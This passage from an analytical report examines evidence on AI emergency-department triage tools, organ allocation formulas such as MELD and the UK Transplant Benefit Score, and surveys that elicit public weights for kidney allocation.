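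Older patients became more common in the urgent levels and younger ones in the lowest levels. Shortness of breath became more common among urgent patients, and chest pain among those rated least urgent. Sending more people with chest pain to a fast track is sensible if the tool can identify the harmless cases, but the study did not follow patients long enough to show whether any of these patients came to harm.

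According to the webinar notice, accuracy improved most for marginalized groups. The evidence is in a companion paper, Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*. In their review of 27 triage studies, Ashour and El-Banna judged a multisite study by Hinson's team to be at serious risk of bias because it had no control group. Hinson, Levin and Steinhart also list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, part of the group that makes the tool. This affiliation doesn't justify dismissing the results, but it is a reason to seek independent replication.

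### What else could have changed

A before-and-after study can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. The six months before launch and the six months after cover different seasons, and emergency departments see different illnesses in winter and summer. These comparisons also ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. The staggered start helps somewhat, since a single outbreak or a new state policy would not coincide with the launch at all three sites. It doesn't control for changes that came with each launch, such as retraining or closer attention from managers.

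The mix of patients may also have changed, since there were 7,840 more visits in the second period. If all the extra visits had been for minor problems and triage had otherwise stayed the same, levels 4 and 5 would have risen to 30.4% of visits. They reached 35.4%, so extra minor cases could explain more than half of the shift, but not all. Most of the extra patients were probably not minor cases, so I expect the tool accounts for more than the remainder.

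I am more sceptical about the financial benefit. Levin and colleagues estimate that the three departments took in $15.4 million more in the second period, mostly because they saw 9.6% more patients, and they credit the tool with making room for them. But a 5% shorter stay makes room for only about 5% more patients. The margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, but by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Either way, a hospital with a full waiting room has a financial reason to buy a tool that moves people through faster, whether or not it finds more critical illness.

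### Where to put the cutoff

Models of this kind rank patients well. The pooled AUC of 0.874 in Ashour and El-Banna's review comes from four studies of adults published between 2018 and 2021. In all four, the model did better than conventional triage, which had AUCs from 0.740 to 0.797. The review's prediction interval suggests a model in a new setting would have an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92.

The quality of the research is much less impressive. Of the 14 prediction-model studies in the review, the reviewers rated one at low risk of bias, six at high risk and seven at unclear risk. Common problems were missing calibration figures and little external validation (testing on patients from places or periods not used to build the model).

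An AUC also doesn't tell a department where to put the cutoff. Take an invented department with 10,000 visits, 300 of them by critically ill patients, and a well-calibrated model:

| Flag patients whose risk is at least | Critically ill patients caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 210 | 90 | 630 |
| 5% | 255 | 45 | 1,230 |
| 2% | 285 | 15 | 2,200 |

Lowering the cutoff from 10% to 5% catches 45 more patients but also adds 600 false alarms, or about 13 for each additional patient. Lowering it again to 2% catches another 30 patients, with about 32 more false alarms for each. All three rows show the same model, with the same AUC.

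Choosing a row means deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Call the patient's risk *p*, the harm of a miss *M* and the harm of a false alarm *F*. It makes sense to flag the patient when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

The two sides are equal when *M* / *F* = (1 − *p*) / *p*. A cutoff of 10% therefore treats a miss as 9 times as bad as a false alarm, a cutoff of 5% as 19 times as bad, and a cutoff of 2% as 49 times as bad. Patient records can help estimate the harms, for example by showing how long other people wait when a false alarm takes up a bed, but they don't show how to weigh a small delay for many people against a serious one for a few. The appropriate cutoff may also vary by the hour, because a false alarm does little harm in a quiet department and much more when patients are lying in corridors.

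This is also why the missing calibration figures matter. If patients with a predicted risk of 5% actually have a 2% risk, a department that chose the 5% cutoff is unintentionally treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

Ashour and El-Banna project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits, or between about one and ten extra false alarms for each additional critical illness caught. Most people would surely accept that trade, provided that nurses still respond quickly to an alarm after a run of false ones.

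### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known warning against installing a model before checking it concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, included in its software. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

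The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays at the cutoff the team examined, and only 843 of those stays involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two thirds of the total. A lower cutoff would have caught more of them, but with an AUC of 0.63 it would also have produced many more false alarms.

The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model, changed the definition of when sepsis begins, and started advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. A model that does this can look accurate by alerting doctors after they already suspect sepsis, when an alert is of little use.

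Epic's model monitored patients throughout a hospital stay, so its failure doesn't mean that triage tools fail too. The three-department tool already had a separate version for each site, which is roughly what Epic later recommended. Epic's failure is still relevant to triage because hundreds of hospitals relied on the developer's accuracy figures, and the hospital that checked them did not get the same results.

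### When the nurse and the tool disagree

Supporters of these tools usually say the nurse is the safeguard. UMass Memorial agreed with its nurses' union that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding KATE. That seems wise, since nurses who fear blame for overriding the tool will do it less often, including when the tool is wrong.

Early in KATE's use at UMass, a nurse disagreed with the tool about how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. DistilINFO's *When Nurses Override AI to Save Lives* describes another case, involving Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada. A sepsis alert went off for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The usual response includes a large volume of intravenous fluid, but Hart objected because she was on dialysis and her body could not easily get rid of the fluid. Hospitals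 and vendors can each find an anecdote that supports their view, so the useful evidence is how overrides turn out on average.

There is little evidence on AI triage tools in working emergency departments. Physician's Weekly describes a department where software assigned the triage score and nurses only occasionally revised it. The low revision rate is hard to interpret, because the software may have been right nearly every time or the nurses may have stopped checking.

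Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses who often agreed generally did better than the tool would have done alone, while those who rarely agreed always did worse than it. The researchers point out that the first group may simply have been better nurses, who knew when the tool's suggestion was wrong, so the result doesn't show that nurses should agree more. Telling nurses to override the tool less might help the weaker ones, but it would lose the cases where a stronger nurse corrects the tool.

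A hospital could check whether nurses' overrides help by looking only at the cases where the nurse and the tool disagree. Suppose they disagree about 100 patients, and later events show that the nurse was right about 60 and the tool about 40. Letting the nurse decide then results in 20 fewer mistakes than following the tool. If the numbers are reversed, the overrides are doing harm, however sensible each one seemed.

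Human judgment doesn't always add anything. At six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai system, researchers asked triage nurses to predict which patients the hospital would admit, and compared their answers with a model's on 46,912 visits. epocrates reports these results:

| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Admitted patients correctly identified | 64.8% | 70.8% |

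Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. The overall accuracy figures make both look better than they are, because the published rates imply that about 20% of patients were admitted, so predicting "not admitted" for everyone would have been right about 80% of the time. Predicting admission is also a narrower task than triage, because it mostly helps a hospital prepare beds and does not require the nurse to judge who might collapse in the waiting room. The results only compare the nurses' predictions with the model's, so they don't show how nurses would respond to the model's advice.

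Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when the evidence contradicts it, is the main reason to doubt that a nurse will catch the tool's mistakes. The clearest measurement comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

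Experience helped, but even the experts followed many of the bad suggestions. Triage nurses might do better because they can see and talk to the patient, or worse because they have only a couple of minutes per patient and others are waiting. Asking nurses to record their own triage level before they see the suggestion would at least show how often it changes their minds, and in which direction.

### A randomised comparison in Istanbul

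Random allocation would remove most of the doubts about before-and-after studies. The only randomised trial in Ashour and El-Banna's review dates from 2014 and concerns remote triage, not a prediction model. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a newer comparison that included an AI tool, at a public hospital in Istanbul. Over 23 days in autumn 2024, nurses triaged three groups of 6,000 adults, each with a different system: Infermedica, a commercial AI tool that asks follow-up questions about symptoms; the Emergency Severity Index; and the Manchester Triage System, a colour-coded scale common in Europe.

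Compared with the Manchester group, patients in the AI group had 61% lower odds of dying in the emergency department and a lower complication rate (4.42% versus 10.25%).

These results are too good to take at face value. The hospital excluded patients who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment. Yet the confidence interval for deaths (an odds ratio between 0.32 and 0.47) is narrow enough to imply roughly 500 deaths in the emergency department among the 12,000 patients in the two groups compared. That would be an extraordinarily high number for patients who arrived in a stable condition. It is also hard to see how a different triage method could prevent so many deaths among patients selected because they were not in immediate danger.

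The paper is also unclear about how patients were allocated to groups. It calls the allocation random, but also describes selecting patients through the hospital's electronic records and balancing the groups by age and sex. Boğa accepts that the study can't firmly establish cause and effect. The study is better treated as a reason to run a careful trial at several hospitals than as evidence that AI triage more than halves mortality.

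### Routing patients before they arrive

England plans to use triage software a step earlier, before the patient reaches any clinician. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, an AI triage tool in the NHS App is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months of the July 2026 announcement, and every app user by April 2028. The next stage will be in London, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* calls the tool My NHS GP.

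Patients describe their problem, and the tool selects further questions based on their answers and may request photos. It then either directs them to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care advice, or sends clinicians a summary to help them prioritise. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the usual ways.

NHS England bases the app's rollout on a trial at one GP practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% and patient satisfaction held steady. A shorter queue helps patients who call, but it mainly shows that others were willing to use the app instead of phoning. It is not evidence that the app sent them to the right place.

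The safeguards also differ from those in an emergency department. No nurse sees the patient, the app usually has no vital signs, and there may be nobody to override it if it recommends a pharmacy or self-care. In Ashour and El-Banna's review, tools that patients use themselves recognised more than 90% of urgent cases but also rated many minor ones as urgent. Suppose 1,000 people use such a tool, 50 of them with an urgent problem, and it correctly classifies 90% of the urgent cases and 80% of the rest. It would direct five people with urgent problems to care that is too slow, and 190 people without one to urgent care, which could add to the crowding that hospital triage tools are supposed to relieve. NHS England could check for missed urgent cases by counting the people who went to an emergency department within a few days of the app directing them to self-care or a pharmacy.

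## Organ allocation formulas in use and their measured effects

Organ allocation is the longest-running case of algorithms deciding who gets scarce care. Most are statistical formulas, not machine learning. Statisticians fit a regression to past patients' records, a committee approves the result, and the weights stay fixed until the committee changes them. National registries record what happens to each patient, so researchers can measure a formula's effects on a scale that isn't yet possible for chatbots or AI triage tools.

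### MELD and the disadvantage to women

Until the mid-1990s, a US patient's priority for a liver depended on time spent waiting and on whether the patient was in intensive care, elsewhere in hospital or at home, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. In 2002 the US adopted the Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD), which predicts survival over three months from three blood tests. Bilirubin rises when the liver stops clearing it, the international normalized ratio (INR) rises when blood clots slowly, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. The original formula is

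MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a man with a bilirubin of 4 mg/dL, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL. His score is 5.2 + 6.6 + 3.9 + 6.4, or about 22. A higher score means a higher place on the list. Patients whose risk the blood tests don't capture, such as those with liver cancer, get extra "exception" points.

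Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average. A woman whose kidneys work no better than this man's might have a creatinine of 1.2, which would give her a score of 20 and rank her below him even though she was just as ill.

*Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites large studies in which women had 30% higher odds of death than men and a 10% higher risk of leaving the list because they had become too sick for surgery. It also reports that women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities for accessing* says MELD created the disparity. It seems more likely that the disparity predated MELD, since some of its causes are unrelated to the formula. For example, women tend to be smaller, and a large donor liver may not fit.

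The current US version, MELD 3.0, took effect in 2023. It adds albumin (a protein the liver makes) to the formula, gives women 1.3 extra points, and caps creatinine at 3.0 mg/dL. In the research behind it, the score moved 15% of women to a more accurate risk category, compared with 4% of men.

*Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, a 2026 study, found that MELD 3.0's better predictions had not yet improved survival for women on the waiting list. This may be partly because the 1.3 points it adds for women is a small change, and extra points can't make a large liver suitable for a small patient. Other formulas might do more, such as the Gender-Equity Model for Liver Allocation (GEMA-Na), which replaces raw creatinine with an estimate of kidney function. In a German cohort, *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems* found that reMELD-Na, a European revision,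 predicted survival best for women, while a version of MELD 3.0 without albumin did best for men.

### How the UK scores transplant benefit

MELD gives priority to the patients likely to die soonest, regardless of how much life a transplant would add. The UK has ranked most adults by transplant benefit since March 2018, when it introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. Planners had simulated ranking by need, outcome and benefit. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

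The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between two predictions, each covering the next five years:

score = expected survival with this donor's liver − expected survival on the waiting list

NHS Blood and Transplant's current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that go into the score. The facts about the patient include age, type of disease, blood test results, and the number and size of any tumours. The computer recalculates every eligible patient's score for each new donor, so a patient might come first for one liver and fourth for the next.

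Both predictions come from Cox regression, which starts from a survival curve for a reference patient and raises or lowers the risk of death according to each patient's characteristics. If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving two years and another patient's characteristics double the risk of death throughout, that patient's chance is 0.8², or 64%. Adding up the chance of being alive on each day for five years gives the expected survival in days, which can't exceed 1,826.

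Survival without a transplant is much harder to predict than survival with one. The sickest patients used to get livers first, so the records rarely show how long they would have lived without one. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) explains that the statisticians compensated by giving more weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list. There were also few data beyond two years, because by then most patients had received a liver, died or left the list. For the updated score, the statisticians agreed to use a curve they had estimated from other registries and existing knowledge, so much of the five-year prediction is informed judgment.

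The original score also mishandled the year in which a patient joined the list. Its data ended in 2012, so the program treated everyone who joined later as if they had joined in the earliest year. For example, it predicted survival for a patient without cancer who joined in 2019 as if they had joined in 2006. The survival curve changed a great deal when the statisticians tried other years.

The score also determined the recipient in only 2,389 of the 6,623 liver transplants during the scheme's first seven and a half years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. It applies only to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria, and only after the most urgent patients and several smaller groups have been considered. Each transplant centre chooses the recipients of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. A random draw sets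 aside 10% of the livers that reach the main list for patients with conditions such as intractable itching, whom the program ranks by waiting time. Surgeons can also decline an offer, and one patient was offered 34 livers.

### Why younger patients score low

The five-year limit affects younger patients most. Here is an invented example:

| Expected years of life in the next five | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
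|---|---|---|
| With a transplant | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Without a transplant | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Gain | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The 60-year-old gets the liver, even though the younger patient might gain more years over a lifetime. The younger patient might live 30 years with a transplant and five without, a gain of 25 years, while the older patient might live 14 years with it and two without, a gain of 12. Because the score ignores everything after year five, even a transplant certain to keep the 30-year-old alive for all five years would add only 1.6 years, still less than the 60-year-old's 2.2.

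With so short a window, ranking by benefit becomes more like ranking by urgency. In the earlier table of three liver patients, B had the largest gain. If only the first five years count, B's gain falls from nine years to two and C's from six to three. A, who would die within a month without a transplant, still gains four years and 11 months and moves into first place.

Attia, Webb and colleagues measured the effect of age in a 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They took blood results and ages from 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit, filled in the other inputs with representative synthetic data, and calculated everyone's score. UKELD is the UK's own measure of how severe liver disease is. The medians were:

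| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The younger and older patients were equally ill by UKELD and by the American and European versions of MELD, but the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. Three quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, while three quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116. Some older patients scored high enough to expect an offer even though their disease was too mild to qualify for the waiting list.

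Nearly all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by about 600 days between the groups, compared with 26 days for predicted survival after a transplant. Older people with the same blood results may well die sooner, but a threefold difference is large, and it comes from the prediction with the weakest data. A longer window would count the decades younger patients can live after a transplant, but it would not correct the waiting-list prediction if that is wrong.

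AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes the hepatologist Palak Trivedi, who told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 can score high enough for priority, however ill. The modelling study had a slightly weaker finding, that many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means very severe disease.

There is a case for helping the 60-year-old first, because they may die before another liver is offered. A 30-year-old who can expect to survive 3.4 of the next five years without a transplant can usually get one later. About 70% of people who join the UK list get a liver within two years. The score does not account for a later transplant because it compares having one today with never having one.

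Waiting does harm that a survival score can't measure, though. Seven patient charities collected accounts of this harm for PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). One patient, who was 39 at transplant, waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Another, transplanted at 27, had planned suicide in case life on the waiting list got worse. The charities want the calculation to include quality of life, give more weight to survival beyond five years, and be peer reviewed and openly explained.

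### The transplant service's defence and its revisions

The transplant service's main defence is that fewer people now die waiting. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reported that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Survival from the day a patient joined the list, which the planners had set out to maximise, improved. Attia, Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the death rate also became equal across age groups, so defenders see moving livers to older patients as correcting an imbalance.

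The early improvement has not held in every year. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Since then, the annual share has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic explains some of that variation, and other changes over the period may also have contributed.

NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score twice. In October 2022 it updated the estimates and survival curves, using patients registered up to 2016. Its statisticians had decided to keep only statistically significant factors. This presumably explains why the current policy lists 16 patient and six donor characteristics, while *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives 21 and seven. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient for patients without cancer.

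The scheme's monitoring committee noticed early on that few livers were going to cancer patients. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) brought the score's behaviour to a wider medical audience. The charities say the service adjusted the algorithm for these patients, but in April 2025 they were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

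The policy that took effect in October 2025 still includes age in the formula. A month earlier, a formal review had produced draft recommendations, described in PSC Support's *NLOS*, that a redesigned scheme should not use age as an unadjusted factor. The draft also proposes a need-based score that includes quality of life, along with an appeals process and a tool for people to calculate their own score. PSC Support, which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, welcomed these proposals but called it "deeply concerning" that changes agreed more than five years earlier had not been made. At the end of 2025, the service's statisticians were helping to evaluate what the review would require.

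### The race term in kidney waiting times

In the United States, a kidney patient who is not yet on dialysis starts accumulating waiting time when estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below (normal is above 90). Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine. For years, a widely used equation multiplied the result by about 1.16 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying research had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function.

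A Black patient could therefore get an estimate of 20.9 when a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex got 18. Only the non-Black patient would be accumulating waiting time. A Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to 17.3 before the adjusted one reached 20, a delay of about 16 months for someone losing two points of function a year. Waiting time counts heavily in kidney allocation, so the delay could prevent the patient from getting a transplant.

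The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the US allocation rules, barred the race-adjusted estimates in 2022. In January 2023 it also told hospitals to identify the Black patients already on their lists who had lost waiting time because of the adjustment, and to restore that time. According to the United Network for Organ Sharing, the contractor that ran the system, more than 14,300 patients had regained an average of two years of waiting time by mid-March 2024.

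In kidney allocation, the race adjustment lowered Black patients' priority by making many of them look healthier than they were. SOFA, which does not adjust for race, raises almost the opposite concern, that higher creatinine lowers Black patients' priority by making them look sicker. Whether an adjustment helps or harms a group depends on how the allocation rule uses the result, so neither adding race to a formula nor removing it guarantees fairness.

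### The lung composite score

US lung allocation used to sort patients into categories and offer each lung to one category at a time, so a patient just outside a boundary could lose to a less urgent one just inside it. In March 2023 the OPTN replaced the categories with a single composite score for each patient, a method it calls continuous distribution. The weights proposed in 2021, which Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) sets out, were these:

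| Part of the score | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Expected survival for one year without a transplant | 25% |
| Expected survival for five years after one | 25% |
| Biology: blood type, immune sensitivity and height | 15% |
| Access for children and past living donors, and ease of getting the lung to the patient | 35% |

The biology points go to patients who are compatible with few donors. Patients with type O blood, for example, can accept only type O lungs, which can also go to patients of any other blood type. Without extra points, type O patients lose some of these lungs to others.

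Patients with blood type O got too few points at first. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating* explains that the simulation used to design the policy had not screened out incompatible blood types. Simulated type O patients could presumably receive lungs that real ones could not, so they appeared to need little help. The live system did screen correctly, and the share of transplants going to type O patients fell. The OPTN's three-month monitoring report showed the drop, and the OPTN changed the blood type points on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the policy launched.

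Transplants for type O patients then increased, but OPTN's *Lung Committee Meeting Summary* (October 2025) still listed a goal of bringing their transplant rates and waiting times closer to those of other patients. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* concludes that the composite score seems to have improved access for short patients and women, while type O patients remain at a disadvantage. It adds that more organs are now allocated out of the order set by the score, which improving the score cannot fix.

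The OPTN's board changed the lung score again in 2026, this time by emergency action. In February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that patients had no date for the change and could not tell how it would affect their scores. It also questioned whether the unanimous recommendations of the OPTN's lung committee had received proper consideration. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the OPTN, has since announced that the changes are in effect.

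### Kidneys and livers still wait for a composite score

The OPTN had planned to extend continuous distribution to other organs, and its kidney and pancreas committees published a first concept paper in 2021. Neither kidneys nor livers have switched to it. In July 2025, the liver committee's chair told members that HRSA had directed the OPTN to pause the work, and members worried about losing momentum (OPTN, 2025). In January 2026, a narrower project called "Optimizing Liver Allocation" was up for a vote on whether to begin development (OPTN, 2026). Livers are currently allocated mainly by MELD 3.0 and distance from the donor hospital.

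The lung experience partly supports both sides of the debate over the pause. A composite score is easier to adjust than a set of categories, and the OPTN corrected the blood type points without rebuilding the system. But one wrong weight in a composite score affects every patient on the list from the first day, and a similar error in kidney allocation could affect far more people because many more are waiting for kidneys than for lungs.

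### Machine learning proposals

The best-known attempt to replace MELD with machine learning is the Optimized Prediction of Mortality, which Bertsimas and colleagues published in 2019. It uses decision trees trained on US waiting-list records to predict whether a patient will die or become too ill for a transplant within three months. In a simulation, allocating livers by this prediction led to about 418 fewer deaths a year than allocating them by MELD.

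That is a large number for a change of formula, but the method was compared with an older MELD and its exception points, so its advantage over MELD 3.0 could be smaller. Simulations can also be wrong, as the lung score showed. No allocation body appears to have adopted the method. The natural place to use it in the United States would have been the liver composite score, which needs a measure of urgency. In June 2025, a month before it learned of the pause, the liver committee was still discussing how that measure would work.

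Other researchers propose predicting more about the patient. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers forecasts of how patients will behave, which might include whether someone will start drinking again after a liver transplant. The attraction is that livers would go to people who keep them longer. The trouble is that a patient who would have stayed sober could lose a liver because similar people did not, and nobody would ever learn of the mistake, since patients who die waiting can't prove a forecast wrong. (Researchers have also learned weights for kidney exchange from the public's choices, which raises the separate question of whose values should count.)

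### How people found the faults

The lung error came to light quickly because the OPTN had committed in advance to checking transplants by blood type and had a national registry with the data to do so. The policy was supposed to protect type O patients, so the fall in their share of transplants was easy to recognize as a problem.

The UK's age effect was harder to recognise as a fault. The scheme's monitoring reports tracked recipients' ages, and the age mix of patients receiving livers changed. But the policy was meant to give livers to the people with the highest predicted benefit, so a shift towards older patients could have meant it was working. The fault became clear only when researchers outside the transplant service compared equally ill patients of different ages, which they could do because the calculation was public enough for them to reproduce.

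Patients could also examine the score, though with more difficulty. AI Snake Oil describes a patient who used an app that calculates the score to discover how it treated younger people, and argues that you can see how a formula behaves without understanding its internals. The charities' complaint that the weights are unclear suggests that few other patients manage this.

Publishing the formulas was not enough to get them corrected quickly in the United States. The MELD formula was public from 2002, but the adjustment for women took two decades. The race multiplier was also in print for years. It may have survived so long because it was in a laboratory equation and not in the allocation rules, where a transplant committee would have been more likely to question it.

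Outsiders still cannot see some of the checking. After the lung error, a group of surgeons asked the OPTN for a report on how many patients it had affected. Pratt, in *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients*, quotes the OPTN's explanation that it keeps its analyses of the causes of such errors confidential so that participants will be candid. That policy is reasonable for a surgeon's mistake in a single operation but harder to defend for an error in a national formula, because patients who lost priority have no other way to find out.

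## Surveys and choice experiments on whose values should count

A committee usually chooses the weights in an allocation formula. Some computer scientists and psychologists have tried to learn them from ordinary people instead. They show participants pairs of patients who need the same organ and ask who should get it. They then calculate how much weight each patient trait had in those choices and put the results into the allocation program.

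### Kidney exchange weights from the public

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) carried out all of these steps in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, two or more patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and a computer program searches for the best set of swaps.

The team first asked 100 online workers to name four traits that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Age got 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, got 53 in favour and 5 against, and other health problems got 44 and 9. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5, and the researchers dropped it because it was so far behind the others. That was a reasonable way to keep the survey short, but it meant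 that the next group of respondents could not give patients priority for having dependents.

The next group was 289 people, also recruited online. Each saw all 28 possible pairs of eight invented patients and chose who in each pair should get the kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

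| Patient | Share of pairings in which people chose this patient | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
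| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. It assumes that

chance of choosing the first patient = first score / (first score + second score)

For a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks against a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer, that gives 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.036), or 66%.

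The team also fitted one weight to each trait. Being 70 multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29. A 70-year-old heavy drinker without cancer therefore scores 0.09 × 0.13, or about 0.012, close to the 0.011 in the table. (The published table seems to list several of the trait-based scores beside the wrong patients. They multiply out as the model requires only when put back in order.)

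Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their program finds the sets of swaps that match the most patients, then picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, and two others each have blood type B and a type A donor. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others but not both, so the program uses the scores to choose which of those two gets a kidney.

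In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary program matched about 62% of each kind of patient. The new one matched about the same share overall, but matched the top-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) made very little difference.

That last result is reassuring because the sizes of the scores are hard to interpret. A score of 1.000 against 0.236 means that most people would choose the first patient, not that saving the first is four times as important. This is mostly not a problem for an exchange that only breaks ties, but it is for a composite score like the one for lungs, because the number of points for each aim affects who comes first.

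### Different answers to the same question

The method assumes that people would give the same answers if asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeating the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed 52 of the 82 people recruited. People departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time when one patient was plainly the better candidate, but 12% to 14% of the time on three contested pairs. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three.

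People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness didn't cause the inconsistency. They were also less consistent when their other choices implied that they rated the two patients almost equally.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, similarly found that people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. People who stay to the end are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so the true rates could be higher.

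Random changes of this size matter less for a group's weights than for one person's. Suppose 70% of people really favour patient A, and everyone gives the opposite answer 13% of the time. The survey will show 0.70 × 0.87 + 0.30 × 0.13, or about 65%, for A, which is a smaller majority but still a majority. A program meant to copy one doctor or one patient can't average out these changes across many people, and Keswani and colleagues found that models were worse at predicting the choices of participants whose answers were unstable.

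Averaging doesn't help if people change their minds for a reason. Some participants in the larger study used fewer traits as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide to their values, or they may have got tired of the task, which would make the earlier ones better. A record of choices doesn't show which happened.

### Reasons that the weights leave out

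*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public as they decided which patients should receive a kidney. Many thought in terms of weights but couldn't put numbers on them. Ten also used cutoffs or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't express. One saw no difference between leaving one child without a parent and leaving two. Others counted dependents only if they were young, or ignored waiting time until it approached five years, when they thought a patient on dialysis was in real danger.

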